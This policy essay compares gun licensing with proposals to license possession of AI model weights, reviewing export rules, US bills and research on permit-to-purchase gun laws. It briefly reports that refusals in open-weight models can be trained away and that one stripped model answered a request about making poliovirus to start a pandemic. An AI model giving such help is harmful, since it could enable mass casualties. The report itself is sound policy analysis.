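# What gun licensing suggests about licensing the possession of AI model weights

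## What would a licence to hold model weights be, and why compare it with a gun licence?

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots and coding assistants is a very large file of numbers, which engineers call the model's weights. During training, computers adjust the weights over weeks or months until the model does well on the text, code and other material its makers give it. When someone types a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, combines them with the weights through an enormous amount of multiplication and addition, and turns the result back into words. The software that does this is fairly short, and much of it is free to download. So a person with the weights and a big enough computer has a working copy of the model and needs nothing more from the company that made it.

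In countries with strict gun laws, a gun licence is official permission to have a gun, and keeping a gun without one is a crime even if the owner never fires it. Under a similar scheme for AI models, a person or company would need a licence to keep a copy of the weights of some powerful class of model, and keeping a copy without one would be an offence.

Such a law would matter much more for open-weight models than for closed ones. The best-known American models are closed, meaning that the maker keeps the weights on computers it controls and customers use the model over the internet, which is usually called hosted access. The maker of an open-weight model puts the weights where anyone can download them, alter them and run them on machines they own or rent. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, describes open weights as the only way an AI can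 really be its user's property, since a company that offers hosted access can change the terms or withdraw the service. He puts the best open-weight models about six months behind the best closed ones and says the gap has held for several years.

The case for restricting possession starts from the same fact. A company that hosts a model can refuse a request, keep a record of it, and close the account of a customer who keeps asking. Someone who holds the weights faces none of these controls. Even if the maker trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, the holder can remove those refusals with further training, in some cases within minutes, according to MacCarthy (2026). *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes how Andrew Yoon, research director of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus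 and start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy does not say whether the answer would have been useful in a laboratory, so the example shows that refusals can be removed but not how much harm would follow.

### Five acts a law could license

A legislature could require permission at at least five points between the data centre where a model is trained and the person who reads its answers. Proposals that sound alike often apply at different points.

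A law could license training, which would be like licensing a gun factory. The campaign group ControlAI wants a licensing system for advanced AI development, according to *The Authoritarian Mind*, a Shooting News Weekly column that calls the group's programme gun-control logic in a new setting. Training the most advanced models takes huge, power-hungry data centres, which even the columnist concedes are hard to hide for long.

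A law could require a licence to publish weights, the step that turns a closed model into an open-weight one. Publishing happens once and nobody can undo it, because the maker cannot recall copies that strangers have already downloaded.

Holding weights means keeping a copy of them on a server or a drive, and running them means loading that copy into a computer and getting answers out of it. With guns these are roughly owning and firing, and the owner is usually the one who fires. With weights, the holder and the runner can easily be different. A site like Hugging Face, where developers post models for others to download, can hold thousands of sets of weights that it never runs. When a start-up runs a model on machines rented from Amazon, it isn't obvious whether the start-up, Amazon or both hold the copy. A possession law would have to define who counts as the holder, since that decides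 who applies for the licence.

Finally, a law could license the use of a hosted model. The nearest gun equivalent is a shooting range that lends out rifles but doesn't let them leave the building.

In a draft federal statute, the policy analyst Dean W. Ball distinguishes four ways of supplying a model: releasing the weights, releasing the weights with the code and training data, serving answers through a website or programming interface, and shipping the model inside a device. The last is awkward for a possession licence because someone who buys a phone with a built-in model holds a set of weights, perhaps without knowing it. Any workable law would therefore need a threshold of size or ability below which nobody needs a licence.

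It also matters whether the authorities can reach the computer running the model. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bipartisan House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI firms to shut down or slow a model the department judged too dangerous. This power over running a model works where the firm controls the computers, but an order to the maker of an open-weight model doesn't affect copies on other people's servers. Controlling those copies requires reaching the people who have them, which is why the comparison with guns applies to holding and running a model.

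### The parts of a gun licence

A strict gun licence is a set of separate rules, each of which can work or fail without the others. The middle column of the table combines rules from countries such as Britain, Germany and Japan, though the details differ between them. The United States has no general federal licence for owning a gun, but some states have permit-to-purchase laws, which require a licence and a background check before a person buys a handgun. The last column sketches rules a legislature could write for model weights.

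| Part of the licence | For a gun | Counterpart for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the person | Police look into the applicant's criminal record, and often into health and character, before they grant the licence | An authority vets the applicant; for a company, it also vets the staff who can reach the files |
| Need test | The applicant shows an accepted reason, such as hunting or target shooting | The applicant shows a task that hosted access cannot serve, such as research on a model's inner workings or work on data that must stay in the building |
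| Registration | An official record links each gun, by its serial number, to its holder | An official record links each authorised copy to a holder and a set of machines |
| Storage rule | The holder keeps the gun in a locked cabinet, and police may inspect it | The holder encrypts the file, limits who can open it and watches for large outgoing transfers; auditors may inspect |
| Sale through licensed dealers | Dealers need their own licence, check the buyer's and keep records | Only approved download sites and cloud companies hand out the weights, and they check and log each recipient |
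| Renewal and revocation | The licence runs out after some years; police can withdraw it and take the guns away | The licence runs out; on withdrawal the holder must delete every copy and satisfy the authority that none remains |
| Penalties | Holding a gun without a licence is a crime, even where nobody comes to harm | Holding the weights without a licence is a crime, even if the holder never runs them |

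Some of these rules are about people. Police can check the convictions of someone applying for a rifle or for a file of weights, and a court can jail either applicant. Whether the check picks out the right people is a separate question for both. Registration, storage, dealing and revocation are harder to carry over because they assume an object that is in one place at a time. Police who revoke a gun licence can collect the gun from the holder's house, but if an authority revokes a licence for weights and the holder hands over a drive, it cannot tell from the drive whether he has kept other copies.

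### Three differences between a gun and a file

The first difference is that model weights are much easier to copy than guns. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has about 405 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the file is roughly 810 gigabytes. It fits on an ordinary one-terabyte drive and takes a little under two hours to transfer over a fast home connection of one gigabit per second, although training the model took Meta thousands of specialised chips. A thief who steals a rifle from a licensed owner adds one rifle to the illegal supply, and the owner will probably notice that it is missing. A thief who copies a set of weights leaves the original in place and can supply everyone who asks. If a small share of licensed gun owners are careless, the system loses only a small share of the guns, but a single leak of weights, meaning the escape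 of a copy from an authorised holder, may defeat the whole system for that model. How often holders leak weights and how far the copies spread therefore matter more than they do with guns.

The second difference is that a copy of the weights is hard to detect. A gun shows up on an X-ray, has a serial number, and leaves marks on the bullets it fires. A weights file can be encrypted and stored among other files under any name. Makers can plant identifying marks in the copies they hand out, but a holder may blur these marks by training the model a little further. Police can search a house for guns, but to find weights they would more likely depend on informants or on records kept by download sites and cloud companies.

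The third difference runs the other way, because a large model needs an expensive computer while a gun needs only ammunition. To answer at a reasonable speed, the computer has to keep all the weights in fast memory. For the 810 gigabytes above, that means at least 34 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each, the amount on a top consumer card of a few years ago. Storing each weight in half a byte cuts the requirement to nine cards, with some loss of quality. Even that is far more than most individuals have at home, so a would-be user has to make a visible purchase or deal with a cloud company. But a model with 8 billion weights needs only about 16 gigabytes in the two-byte format, which a good laptop can manage, and small models keep getting better. So hardware gives a licensing authority some control over the largest models and very little over the small ones. Alexander makes the related point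 that people who have the weights can use a model but cannot develop it further without the computing power of a big laboratory. He therefore finds open weights less alarming than he did in 2016, when he feared that anyone with a leaked model could become a leading laboratory.

### How people use the comparison

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, uses guns to argue for restriction. He opposes a general ban on open-weight models but wants to ban those that fail a safety assessment. He expects critics to reply that only outlaws would then have them. He answers that governments have banned guns anyway, to the great benefit of public safety, and that a ban on models could work through the download sites and cloud companies most people depend on.

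*OSD 384*, published in July 2026 by the gun-rights group Open Source Defense, reaches the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. It followed a government order to Anthropic in June and 20 days without open access to the company's Fable model. People usually defend technology from the state with the First Amendment, which protects speech. The group thinks the Second Amendment, on the right to bear arms, "is the better fit", because it is meant to spread a technology widely even though that technology is dangerous. The group would extend the same protection to making, selling, buying and possessing AI.

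Alexander reports that opponents of restrictions on open weights have a version of the gun slogan, "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". He says he is neutral. He doubts that open weights will last, expects governments to ban them after the first serious attack, and thinks campaigning for a ban before then would cost a great deal and fail.

Of the three, only Open Source Defense discusses licensing. It argues that the world would be sadder and poorer if governments had licensed all innovation on the web in 1995. The slogan about outlaws and MacCarthy's rebuttal of it are both about bans. A licence is different because it lets some people have the thing on conditions, and the honest hobbyist whom the slogan is meant to protect could in principle apply for one. That weakens the slogan, but a slow, costly or arbitrary licence can still amount to a ban for everyone except large companies.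 The difference between a ban and a licence also means that a country's success or failure in banning guns is only indirect evidence about a licence for weights. Better evidence comes from places that have tried the separate parts of licensing.

### The law in December 2026

The United States came closest to licensing weights through export control law, which requires permission before certain goods and technology leave the country. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that, in the words of BIS, "adds a new control on artificial intelligence (AI) model weights". The control, numbered 4E091, covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a scale at or beyond the largest models of the day. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that it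 came with new controls on advanced chips and security requirements for storing them.

The entry left out any model whose weights the maker had published. The bureau reasoned that the economic and social benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being. The entry also left out closed models weaker than the best published one, because the bureau thought nobody would bother to steal them. Each stronger open-weight release therefore freed more closed models from control. If Alexander is right about the six-month gap, a closed model would have stayed under control for about half a year after it appeared.

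Even if enforced, 4E091 would have fallen well short of a possession licence, because it governed transfers abroad and to foreigners. An American company could have kept the same weights on its own servers at home without permission. In the end, exporters never had to comply with the rule. It took effect on 13 January 2025 with a compliance deadline of 15 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal repeal and a replacement.

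Members of Congress have since introduced several bills that involve model weights. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit advanced models, including their weights, to the Energy Department for evaluation before deployment, according to Reason (2025). The requirement would apply to developers, not to people who only download a model.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, goes much further. It would permanently outlaw artificial superintelligence, defined as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or a system able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). The Act would also halt work on systems trained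 with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before development and obtain final approval before public release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

The licence described so far covers making and selling. On possession, the sponsors' summary of the bill differs from its text. In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar say that nobody may "develop or deploy" superintelligent systems, and they do not mention holding them. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason in November, points out that the bill would bar any person from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits. These include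 the capacity to automate AI research or greatly speed it up, to break into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions. Because the sponsors have said that current models can hack and can automate research, Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw what the leading laboratories make today.

If that reading is right, the bill also covers private individuals who keep a downloaded open-weight model with one of the listed traits, unless a court decides that a file nobody is running isn't yet a "system". The penalties go up to 20 years in prison and cover reckless as well as deliberate violations. The sponsors compare them with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Private holders would have no licence to apply for, because the charter is for companies that build or sell, so on possession the bill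 is a ban. Schlangen objects that it punishes people for what a system could do rather than for harm it has done. That is a fair description, but it also fits every gun licence, because governments make unlicensed possession a crime so that they can step in before anyone fires a gun.

The bill has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has talked of a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would cover only AI that builds better AI. The Trump administration runs a voluntary safety review of new models, which, according to MacCarthy, apparently excludes open-weight models.

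No country appears to require a licence just to hold the weights of a general-purpose model. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that put such models on the market, and China's rules on generative AI apply to firms that offer services to the public. The closest thing to a possession rule is a British proposal that covers a much narrower kind of model. In February 2025 the government introduced a bill in Parliament that would make it a crime to possess an AI model made to generate images of child sexual abuse, punishable by up to five years in prison.

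## Do gun licences reduce deaths?

Licences to possess AI model weights have no track record, but handgun licences do, and the most useful evidence on them comes from the United States. Britain and Japan have far stricter rules, but when a whole country has licensed guns for decades, researchers have little to compare it with. American states adopt and repeal gun laws at different times, so researchers can estimate the laws' effects by comparing states that change their laws with states that don't.

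Under a permit-to-purchase law, a gun buyer must apply for a licence from a government authority, usually the police or the sheriff. According to The American Conservative, the agency often interviews the applicant, and the law also covers private sales between individuals, which the federal background check does not. In Missouri, applicants went to the sheriff in person for a permit that was valid for 30 days, according to a briefing by Daniel Webster (2022), a gun policy researcher at Johns Hopkins University.

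Missouri buyers needed permission to get a handgun but not to keep it. The closest equivalent for model weights would be to check each person who wants to download a model, without later controlling how they store it or who they give copies to.

### A stand-in for the state that changed its law

Gun killings fell across much of the United States in the second half of the 1990s, so a fall in Connecticut after 1995 is weak evidence that the law worked. The best-known studies use a technique called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened there without the law. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* (Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 17 studies of gun laws that use this technique.

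The researchers begin with a pool of donor states, which neither had nor adopted a similar law during the period. They give each donor a weight of zero or more, and the weights must add up to one. A computer searches for the weights that make the donors' weighted average death rate follow that of the treated state (the one that changed its law) as closely as possible in the years before the change, usually by minimising the sum of squared differences. Most studies also match on things like poverty, age and alcohol consumption. The researchers then apply the same weights to the years after the change. The estimated effect is the gap between the weighted average and the treated state's real death rate.

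Here is an example with invented numbers, in firearm homicides per 100,000 people.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Average after the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State that passes the law | 6.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Donor A | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Donor B | 9.0 | 8.5 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| Donor C | 12.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 60% of A plus 40% of B | 6.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 8.0 |

No single donor closely resembles the treated state, but a mix of 60% of A and 40% of B matches it exactly in all three years before the law. Real matches are never this exact. After the law, the mix is at 8.0 and the state is at 6.4, so the estimate is a 20% reduction. Comparing the state only with itself would have shown a fall from 7.0 to 6.4, about 9%, and would have missed the rise in the other states.

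Suppose B changed its own gun laws and so should be left out of the pool. Without B, the best available mix is 72% of A and 28% of C. That mix gives 6.1 for year 3, when the true figure was 7.0, and 6.8 for the period after the law. The estimated reduction drops from 20% to about 6%. The result can depend heavily on one donor, and the poor match in year 3 is a reason to give the second estimate little weight.

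To check whether a gap of this size could be due to chance, researchers in 16 of the 17 studies that Degli Esposti and colleagues reviewed repeated the analysis for each donor, as if it had passed the law in the same year. If Connecticut's gap is the largest among 40 states (Connecticut and 39 donors), the probability of that happening by chance is about one in 40. With only 39 donors, the test cannot give a lower probability, however many lives the law saved.

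### Connecticut and Missouri

Connecticut's permit law took effect in October 1995. In *Association between Connecticut's permit-to-purchase handgun law and homicides*, Rudolph, Stuart and colleagues (2015) used data from 1984 to 2005 to compare Connecticut with a mix of states drawn from a pool of 39. They estimated that firearm homicide over the law's first ten years was 40% lower than it would have been otherwise. They found no fall in homicide by other means, such as stabbing, which a better economy or better policing would probably have reduced too. The magazine *Governing* reports that the estimated reduction amounts to about 296 deaths, and lists the states in the mix as Rhode Island, New Hampshire, Nevada, Maryland and California.

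California had required background checks on private gun sales since 1991, and Maryland had required them for handguns since 1996. The stand-in for a Connecticut without permits therefore included states with compulsory checks. If those checks saved lives, 40% is too low an estimate of the effect of a permit law compared with no law at all.

The NSSF, the firearm industry's trade association, said in *Weak Bloomberg Study Draws Unfounded Conclusions* (2015) that the study cherry-picked its years and variables. The Crime Prevention Research Center made the same charge in *Bloomberg's School of Public Health Cherry Picked Claim* (2015). The complaint about years has some merit. McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues (2020), in *Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide*, followed Connecticut for another 12 years, to 2017, and estimated a 28% reduction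 in firearm homicide. Rudolph and colleagues also found a smaller fall when they compared Connecticut with other states without weighting them. The 40% figure is best read as the top of the range of estimates.

The effects of other gun laws are harder to rule out. Connecticut barred people with convictions for violent misdemeanours (less serious crimes, such as simple assault) from buying guns in October 1994, a year before the permit law. In 1999 it became the first state to let police seize guns from people they judged dangerous. The comparison with non-gun homicide can't separate the effects of these laws from those of the permit law, because any gun law that worked would reduce gun deaths and not others. Some of the fall that McCourt and colleagues credit to permits, especially in suicide, may be due to the seizure law. Another team in the review estimated that the seizure law cut firearm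 suicide by 2% at first and by 14% after 2007, when police began using it far more.

Missouri repealed its 86-year-old permit law on 28 August 2007. McCourt and colleagues estimated that by 2017 firearm homicide was 47% higher, and firearm suicide 24% higher, than they would have been without the repeal. Connecticut Public (2019) reported an increase in firearm homicide of only 17 to 27% for the years up to 2016. Estimates this far apart for one state over nearly the same period suggest that the method is imprecise, so it seems safer to trust the direction of the effect than its size. Missouri also lowered the minimum age for carrying a concealed gun twice after the repeal, to 19 in 2014, so the later years reflect both the repeal and looser carry rules.

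The evidence on suicide in Missouri is weaker still. *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws*, a study of adolescents and young adults, reports a rise of about 22% in firearm suicide among people aged 19 to 24 after the repeal. But non-gun suicide in that age group had started to run above the comparison in 2006, the year before the repeal, so something other than the permit change probably contributed too. Crifasi and colleagues (2015) estimated a 16% rise in Missouri and a 15% fall in Connecticut, but only the Connecticut result also appeared in their simpler before-and-after trend analysis.

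Connecticut and Missouri together are more persuasive than either state alone. If the permit laws had no effect, something unrelated lowered gun deaths in Connecticut from around the time it adopted permits, and something else unrelated raised them in Missouri from around the time it dropped them. That is possible, but less likely than one state's comparison being misleading.

A small circle of researchers produced much of this work, which is a reason for caution. One academic co-authored seven of the 17 studies in the review, and Webster is an author of both Connecticut homicide papers. At least one researcher outside that circle has studied Missouri. The economist Morgan Williams, then at Barnard College, used a newer version of the method on individual cities, and his estimates in *Gun Violence in Black and White* (2021) also suggest that gun violence grew rapidly after the repeal.

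Newer studies extend the result to other outcomes. *Association of firearm purchaser licensing laws with intimate partner homicide*, a 2025 study of four states, covers killings by spouses and partners from 1990 to 2019. After Missouri's repeal, gun killings by partners rose by 27.6% and all killings by partners rose by 21.0%. The rise in the total suggests that the additional gun killings did not merely replace killings by other means. The increase was among Black victims, and gun killings of white victims did not change significantly. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* covers people who reached hospital alive between 2000 and 2016. It reports that these hospitalizations fell by 32.3% where a state adopted licensing and rose by 35.7% after Missouri's repeal.

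### Background checks without a licence

Getting a permit involves a background check, so it would be useful to know whether the check alone reduces deaths. According to *Statistical methods to estimate the impact of gun policy on gun violence* (2024), many American states require no check when one private person sells a gun to another. Others have required one without introducing permits, by making the buyer and seller go to a licensed dealer who runs the check.

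Studies of those states have found no clear effect on gun deaths. In 1991 California extended its checks and barred people convicted of violent misdemeanours from having guns. Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues compared it with 32 other states and found no significant change in firearm homicide or suicide. Kagawa and colleagues found no change in Indiana and Tennessee after both dropped their checks on private sales in 1998. McCourt and colleagues found no clear effect in Pennsylvania or Maryland.

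| Change in the law | Study | Years of data | Firearm homicide | Firearm suicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut adopts permits, 1995 | Rudolph and colleagues | 1984–2005 | −40% | not studied |
| Connecticut adopts permits, 1995 | Crifasi and colleagues (2015) | 1981–2012 | not studied | −15% |
| Connecticut adopts permits, 1995 | McCourt and colleagues | 1985–2017 | −28% | −33% |
| Missouri repeals permits, 2007 | Crifasi and colleagues (2015) | 1981–2012 | not studied | +16% |
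| Missouri repeals permits, 2007 | McCourt and colleagues | 1985–2017 | +47% | +24% |
| California extends checks, 1991 | Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues | 1981–2000 | no significant change | no significant change |
| Pennsylvania (1995) and Maryland (1996) extend checks | McCourt and colleagues | 1985–2017 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Indiana and Tennessee drop checks, 1998 | Kagawa and colleagues | from 1981 and 1994, to 2008 | no change | no change |

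Studies that pool many states find the same contrast between permit laws and background checks alone, but their estimates are smaller. Crifasi and colleagues (2018) studied large urban counties from 1984 to 2015. In their corrected figures, permit laws are associated with an 11% reduction in firearm homicide, and background checks without permits with a 10% increase. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, which covers 1976 to 2022, estimates an 18.3% reduction for permit laws and finds no effect for checks at the point of sale.

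Crifasi and colleagues' model links background checks with more firearm homicides, and bans on gun purchases by violent misdemeanants with a 24% increase. Legislators more likely pass such laws when violence is already rising than cause murders by passing them, which is a reason to doubt all the effects in the table. A similar problem could make permits look more effective than they are, if peaceful states are the ones that adopt them. The 1976–2022 study acknowledges this and does not conclude that permits caused the reduction. Synthetic control handles the problem better because it matches the trend before the law, and it gives larger effects.

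A permit might work where a background check does not partly because of compliance. A law requiring background checks on private sales can save lives only if people obey it. After states passed such laws, the number of checks rose in Delaware and Oregon but not in Washington, where gun owners held an "I will not comply" rally, or in Colorado, where many county law enforcement officials announced that they would not enforce the law. A private seller who skips the check risks little because nobody sees the sale. Cassandra Crifasi told Connecticut Public in 2019 that nobody had shown that background checks alone reduce gun violence.

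Under a permit law, buyers have to visit the police before they have a sale to hide, and honest sellers only have to ask to see the permit. The visit also hinders straw buyers, who have a clean record and buy guns for people who don't have one. Missouri's repeal of its permit law was associated with a rise of about ten percentage points, from 2008 to 2019, in the share of crime guns that police recovered within a year of sale. This is what one would expect if the law had hindered straw buyers, because guns recovered that soon after sale often came through them.

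In December 2012, Michigan stopped requiring permits for handguns bought from licensed dealers but kept them for private sales. The study of hospital admissions finds no significant change in injuries. Dealers had to run a federal background check anyway, so permits may matter mainly for private sales, where Michigan still required them.

The evidence above favours permits over background checks alone, but the most careful review of the field rates the evidence for checks more highly. The research organisation RAND has spent ten years grading studies of American gun laws, and in January 2026 it published the last scheduled edition of *The Science of Gun Policy*, which draws on 207 studies. RAND (2026) says the new edition provides increased confidence that permit laws may reduce total and firearm homicides. Even so, the evidence for permits is rated only "limited", according to Napoletano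 (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*. The evidence that dealer checks reduce firearm homicide is rated "moderate", as is the evidence that extending checks to private sales reduces total homicide. Only laws with the strongest research behind them, such as those on keeping guns away from children, reach the top grade, "supportive".

The grades reflect how much sound research points the same way, not how many lives a law saves, so a law that few states have changed is unlikely to get a high one. By the time of Degli Esposti and colleagues' review, synthetic control studies of permits and deaths had covered two states, compared with five for changes in background checks. But the shortage of permit states can't explain why private-sale checks got a moderate rating despite null results from California, Indiana, Tennessee, Maryland and Pennsylvania. The reasonable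 reading is that both kinds of law probably help, that checks on private sales do little where people ignore them, and that the extra benefit of a permit is likely but unproved. The evidence isn't strong enough to tell a legislature that licences work and checks don't.

### Australia's agreement of 1996

The best-known case outside the United States is the National Firearms Agreement, which Australia's governments adopted in 1996 after a mass shooting at Port Arthur in Tasmania. They banned many semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, bought back about 650,000 guns and tightened licensing, partly by requiring applicants to show a genuine reason for owning a gun.

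Gun deaths in Australia were already falling before the 1996 National Firearms Agreement, and much of the long dispute over the agreement is about that trend. Because of it, average death rates would be lower after the law than before even if the law did nothing. Extending the old trend in a straight line assumes that it would have continued for another decade, and trends often don't. Gun deaths also have less room to fall once they are low, so the death rate can look flat even if the law works.

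Bartos and colleagues compared Australia with a synthetic Australia built from 28 other countries, using data from 1967 to 2007, rather than assuming a straight-line trend. Homicide fell significantly relative to the synthetic Australia, but suicide did not. Deaths in motor accidents, which a gun law shouldn't affect, did not change either. Bartos and colleagues suggest that suicide held steady because the buyback covered only military-style rifles and shotguns. That may be right, but it isn't obvious why removing those guns would reduce murders and not suicides. The comparison also has weaknesses. They matched countries only on past death rates, because data on poverty, age and so on were missing for too many of them, and they did not exclude countries that had run their own buybacks.

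Even if homicide did fall because of the agreement, nobody can say how much of the fall came from licensing, because the ban, the buyback and the licence rules were introduced together. The same problem applies to Massachusetts, which made 23 changes to its gun laws in 1998. Firearm suicide stayed lower there afterwards, but total suicide fell only for a few years. Two American states that each changed one main rule are better evidence about licensing alone than Australia.

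### Frequent harms and rare ones

Nearly all the deaths in these studies happen one or two at a time. More than half of American gun deaths are suicides, many of them in a crisis that would have passed, and many of the killings grow out of quarrels. A permit law requires a person in that state of mind to visit the sheriff and wait some days before getting a new handgun. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the wait rather than the vetting. Napoletano reports that RAND finds moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce firearm suicide and total homicide, although they screen nobody out.

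Some misuse of model weights is also frequent and small in scale, such as fraud or faked sexual images of a classmate, and having to wait for a licence and put a name on record might deter some of the people who do it. But most proposals to restrict powerful weights respond to the fear that somebody will use a model to start an epidemic or bring down a power grid. A person planning that has months of work ahead, so waiting a few weeks for a licence would not change their mind. A licence would have to stop them through vetting or the fear of leaving a trail.

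Mass shootings are the closest match in gun research to this kind of harm, since they are rare, kill many people and often involve planning. Webster and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence concerning the regulation of firearms design, sale, and carrying*, found significantly fewer fatal mass shootings in states that licensed handgun buyers and in states that banned large-capacity magazines. They found no such link for background checks without a licence or for bans on assault weapons. They consider licences that require a fingerprint check the most promising, since a buyer cannot pass one with a borrowed identity. The Trace (2024), a gun violence news site, reported that RAND had raised its rating of the evidence on licensing and mass shootings to "limited", and Napoletano gives the same rating for 2026.

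RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* explains why stronger evidence is hard to get. Suppose a state averages one fatal mass shooting every two years, and a new law halves the rate. Over ten years, the state should expect two or three shootings instead of five. But even without the law, it would have two or fewer in about one decade out of eight by chance. One state's record therefore can't establish whether the law worked, and there are only 50 states. A catastrophe caused with model weights might happen once in a generation or never, so a government that licensed weights would probably never learn from death figures whether the licence had helped.

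A licence that stops only some people could still be worth having. If ten people each used a dangerous model to attempt mass murder, with a one-in-ten chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65%. If a licence kept the weights from three of them, the chance would fall to about 52%, a large gain even though the other seven still got the weights. Three in ten is roughly the proportion by which McCourt and colleagues think Connecticut's permits cut gun homicide. But this calculation assumes that the three who are refused go without, as refused gun buyers sometimes do, and one leaked copy could supply all of them.

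## Should applicants have to show that they need the thing itself?

Under the permit laws in Connecticut and Missouri, a buyer with a clean record got a permit, whatever he wanted the handgun for. Many other countries also ask why an applicant wants a gun, and refuse anyone without an accepted reason, even if his record is clean.

A need test suits model weights better than guns in one respect. Refusing a rifle to a harmless target shooter does little for public safety, because the rifle would probably never have harmed anyone. Refusing the weights to a harmless company can help, because it leaves one fewer server from which they could leak, and a single leak may be enough to spread them widely. So the test could be useful for weights even if it never turned away a dangerous applicant. Its usefulness depends on whether officials can run it properly and on how many applicants really need more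 than hosted access.

### What applicants have to prove

Under the 2017 text of Australia's *National Firearms Agreement*, every licence holder needs a "genuine reason" from a fixed list. The list includes target shooting, hunting, farm work and collecting, and the agreement expressly rules out personal protection. For any gun outside Category A, the least restricted class, applicants must also show a genuine need for that type of gun.

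Britain has a similar "good reason" test for rifles, which the Home Office describes in its *Guide on Firearms Licensing Law* (2026) as "neither confined to need nor equated with desire". Applicants should show that they will use the gun regularly for work, sport or leisure, and they make the case separately for each rifle. A deer stalker names land where he may shoot, and the police can check that deer are likely to be there. A target shooter must belong to an approved club, and Lancashire Police don't accept probationary members. The test also covers ammunition. Holding 1,000 rounds is reasonable for most regular target shooters, but saving money by buying in bulk is not a good reason.

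British rules are much looser for shotguns. One certificate covers any number of them, and the burden is on the police to show that an applicant has no good reason to have one. After shootings with lawfully held shotguns in Keyham and on Skye, the Home Office promised to consult on whether the two sets of rules should differ so much. The consultation had still not started in September 2026, according to ShootingUK's *Shotgun licensing consultation 'in due course'* (2026).

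Germany's Weapons Act requires applicants to show a need (*Bedürfnis*), and the test relies more on a record of past shooting than on promises. Japan is stricter and ties each permit to one gun and one purpose: hunting, pest control or target shooting.

| | Proof when applying | Check later |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Club membership for target shooters; usually a landowner's permission for hunters | Varies by state; New South Wales and Western Australia set a yearly minimum of shooting |
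| Britain, rifles | Club membership, or land where the applicant may shoot | At renewal, every five years; police can withdraw permission for a single gun |
| Britain, shotguns | None | At renewal, but police must show that a good reason is missing |
| Germany, target shooters | A year of regular club shooting, and a certificate from a shooting association that the sport requires the gun | Every five years; ten years after the first gun, club membership is enough |
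| Japan | Evidence of the purpose for each gun; usually ten years with a shotgun before a rifle | Yearly police inspection; police can cancel the permit for a gun left unused too long |

In the year to March 2025, police in England and Wales refused 5% of new applications for firearm certificates, which cover rifles, and 7% of new applications for shotgun certificates, according to *Firearm and shotgun certificates, April 2024 to March 2025* (2025). These figures combine every ground for refusal, so they don't isolate the need test. Still, firearm certificates have the stricter test and the lower refusal rate. Either people without a good reason don't apply for rifles, or applicants can easily supply one. Australian experience suggests that the second explanation can matter a great deal.

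### How a need test turns into a formality

A Queenslander who wants a rifle for target shooting can meet the genuine-reason rule by joining the Sporting Shooters Association of Australia (SSAA), which advertises that new members can join from home. *The hole in Australia's gun laws* (Predavec, Campbell and Grundy, 2026) says this takes five minutes on a web form. According to its table of state rules, five of the eight states and territories never require target shooters to do any shooting. South Australia requires no proof from hunters. In Western Australia, farmers sold "property letters" giving permission to shoot on their land, often to buyers who did not intend to go there, until the state overhauled the system.

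New South Wales is one of the stricter states. It requires target shooters to take part in at least four club events a year, and hunters who qualify through a club to take part in at least two. But at least 215,835 licences there list hunting or target shooting as a reason, while a national survey of sport suggests that at most 35,761 people in the state did either in a year. These figures come from the Australia Institute, a think tank that wants tighter gun laws. The comparison is rough, because someone who shoots rabbits on a cousin's farm may not mention it in a survey about sport, and some licence holders have given up shooting. Even if the survey missed four shooters out of five, there would still be about 37,000 more licences than shooters. Predavec and colleagues doubt that anyone enforces these minimums.

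After the Bondi shooting of December 2025, New South Wales decided to make club membership compulsory for licence holders. The SSAA's state branch tells members in *Genuine Reasons Explained* (2026) that its membership will satisfy the rule for hunters and that online meetings count as attendance, so a hunter could keep his licence for years without firing a shot.

The test also does little to stop people who are willing to lie. A Victorian coroner investigated the suicide of a man who had given hunting as his reason and had told friends that he "only ever shot at trees". In another case, a man joined a gun club in New South Wales to qualify for a licence and then travelled to Victoria, where he committed a murder-suicide. Both had a reason on paper, and the licensing authority had no practical way of knowing what they intended.

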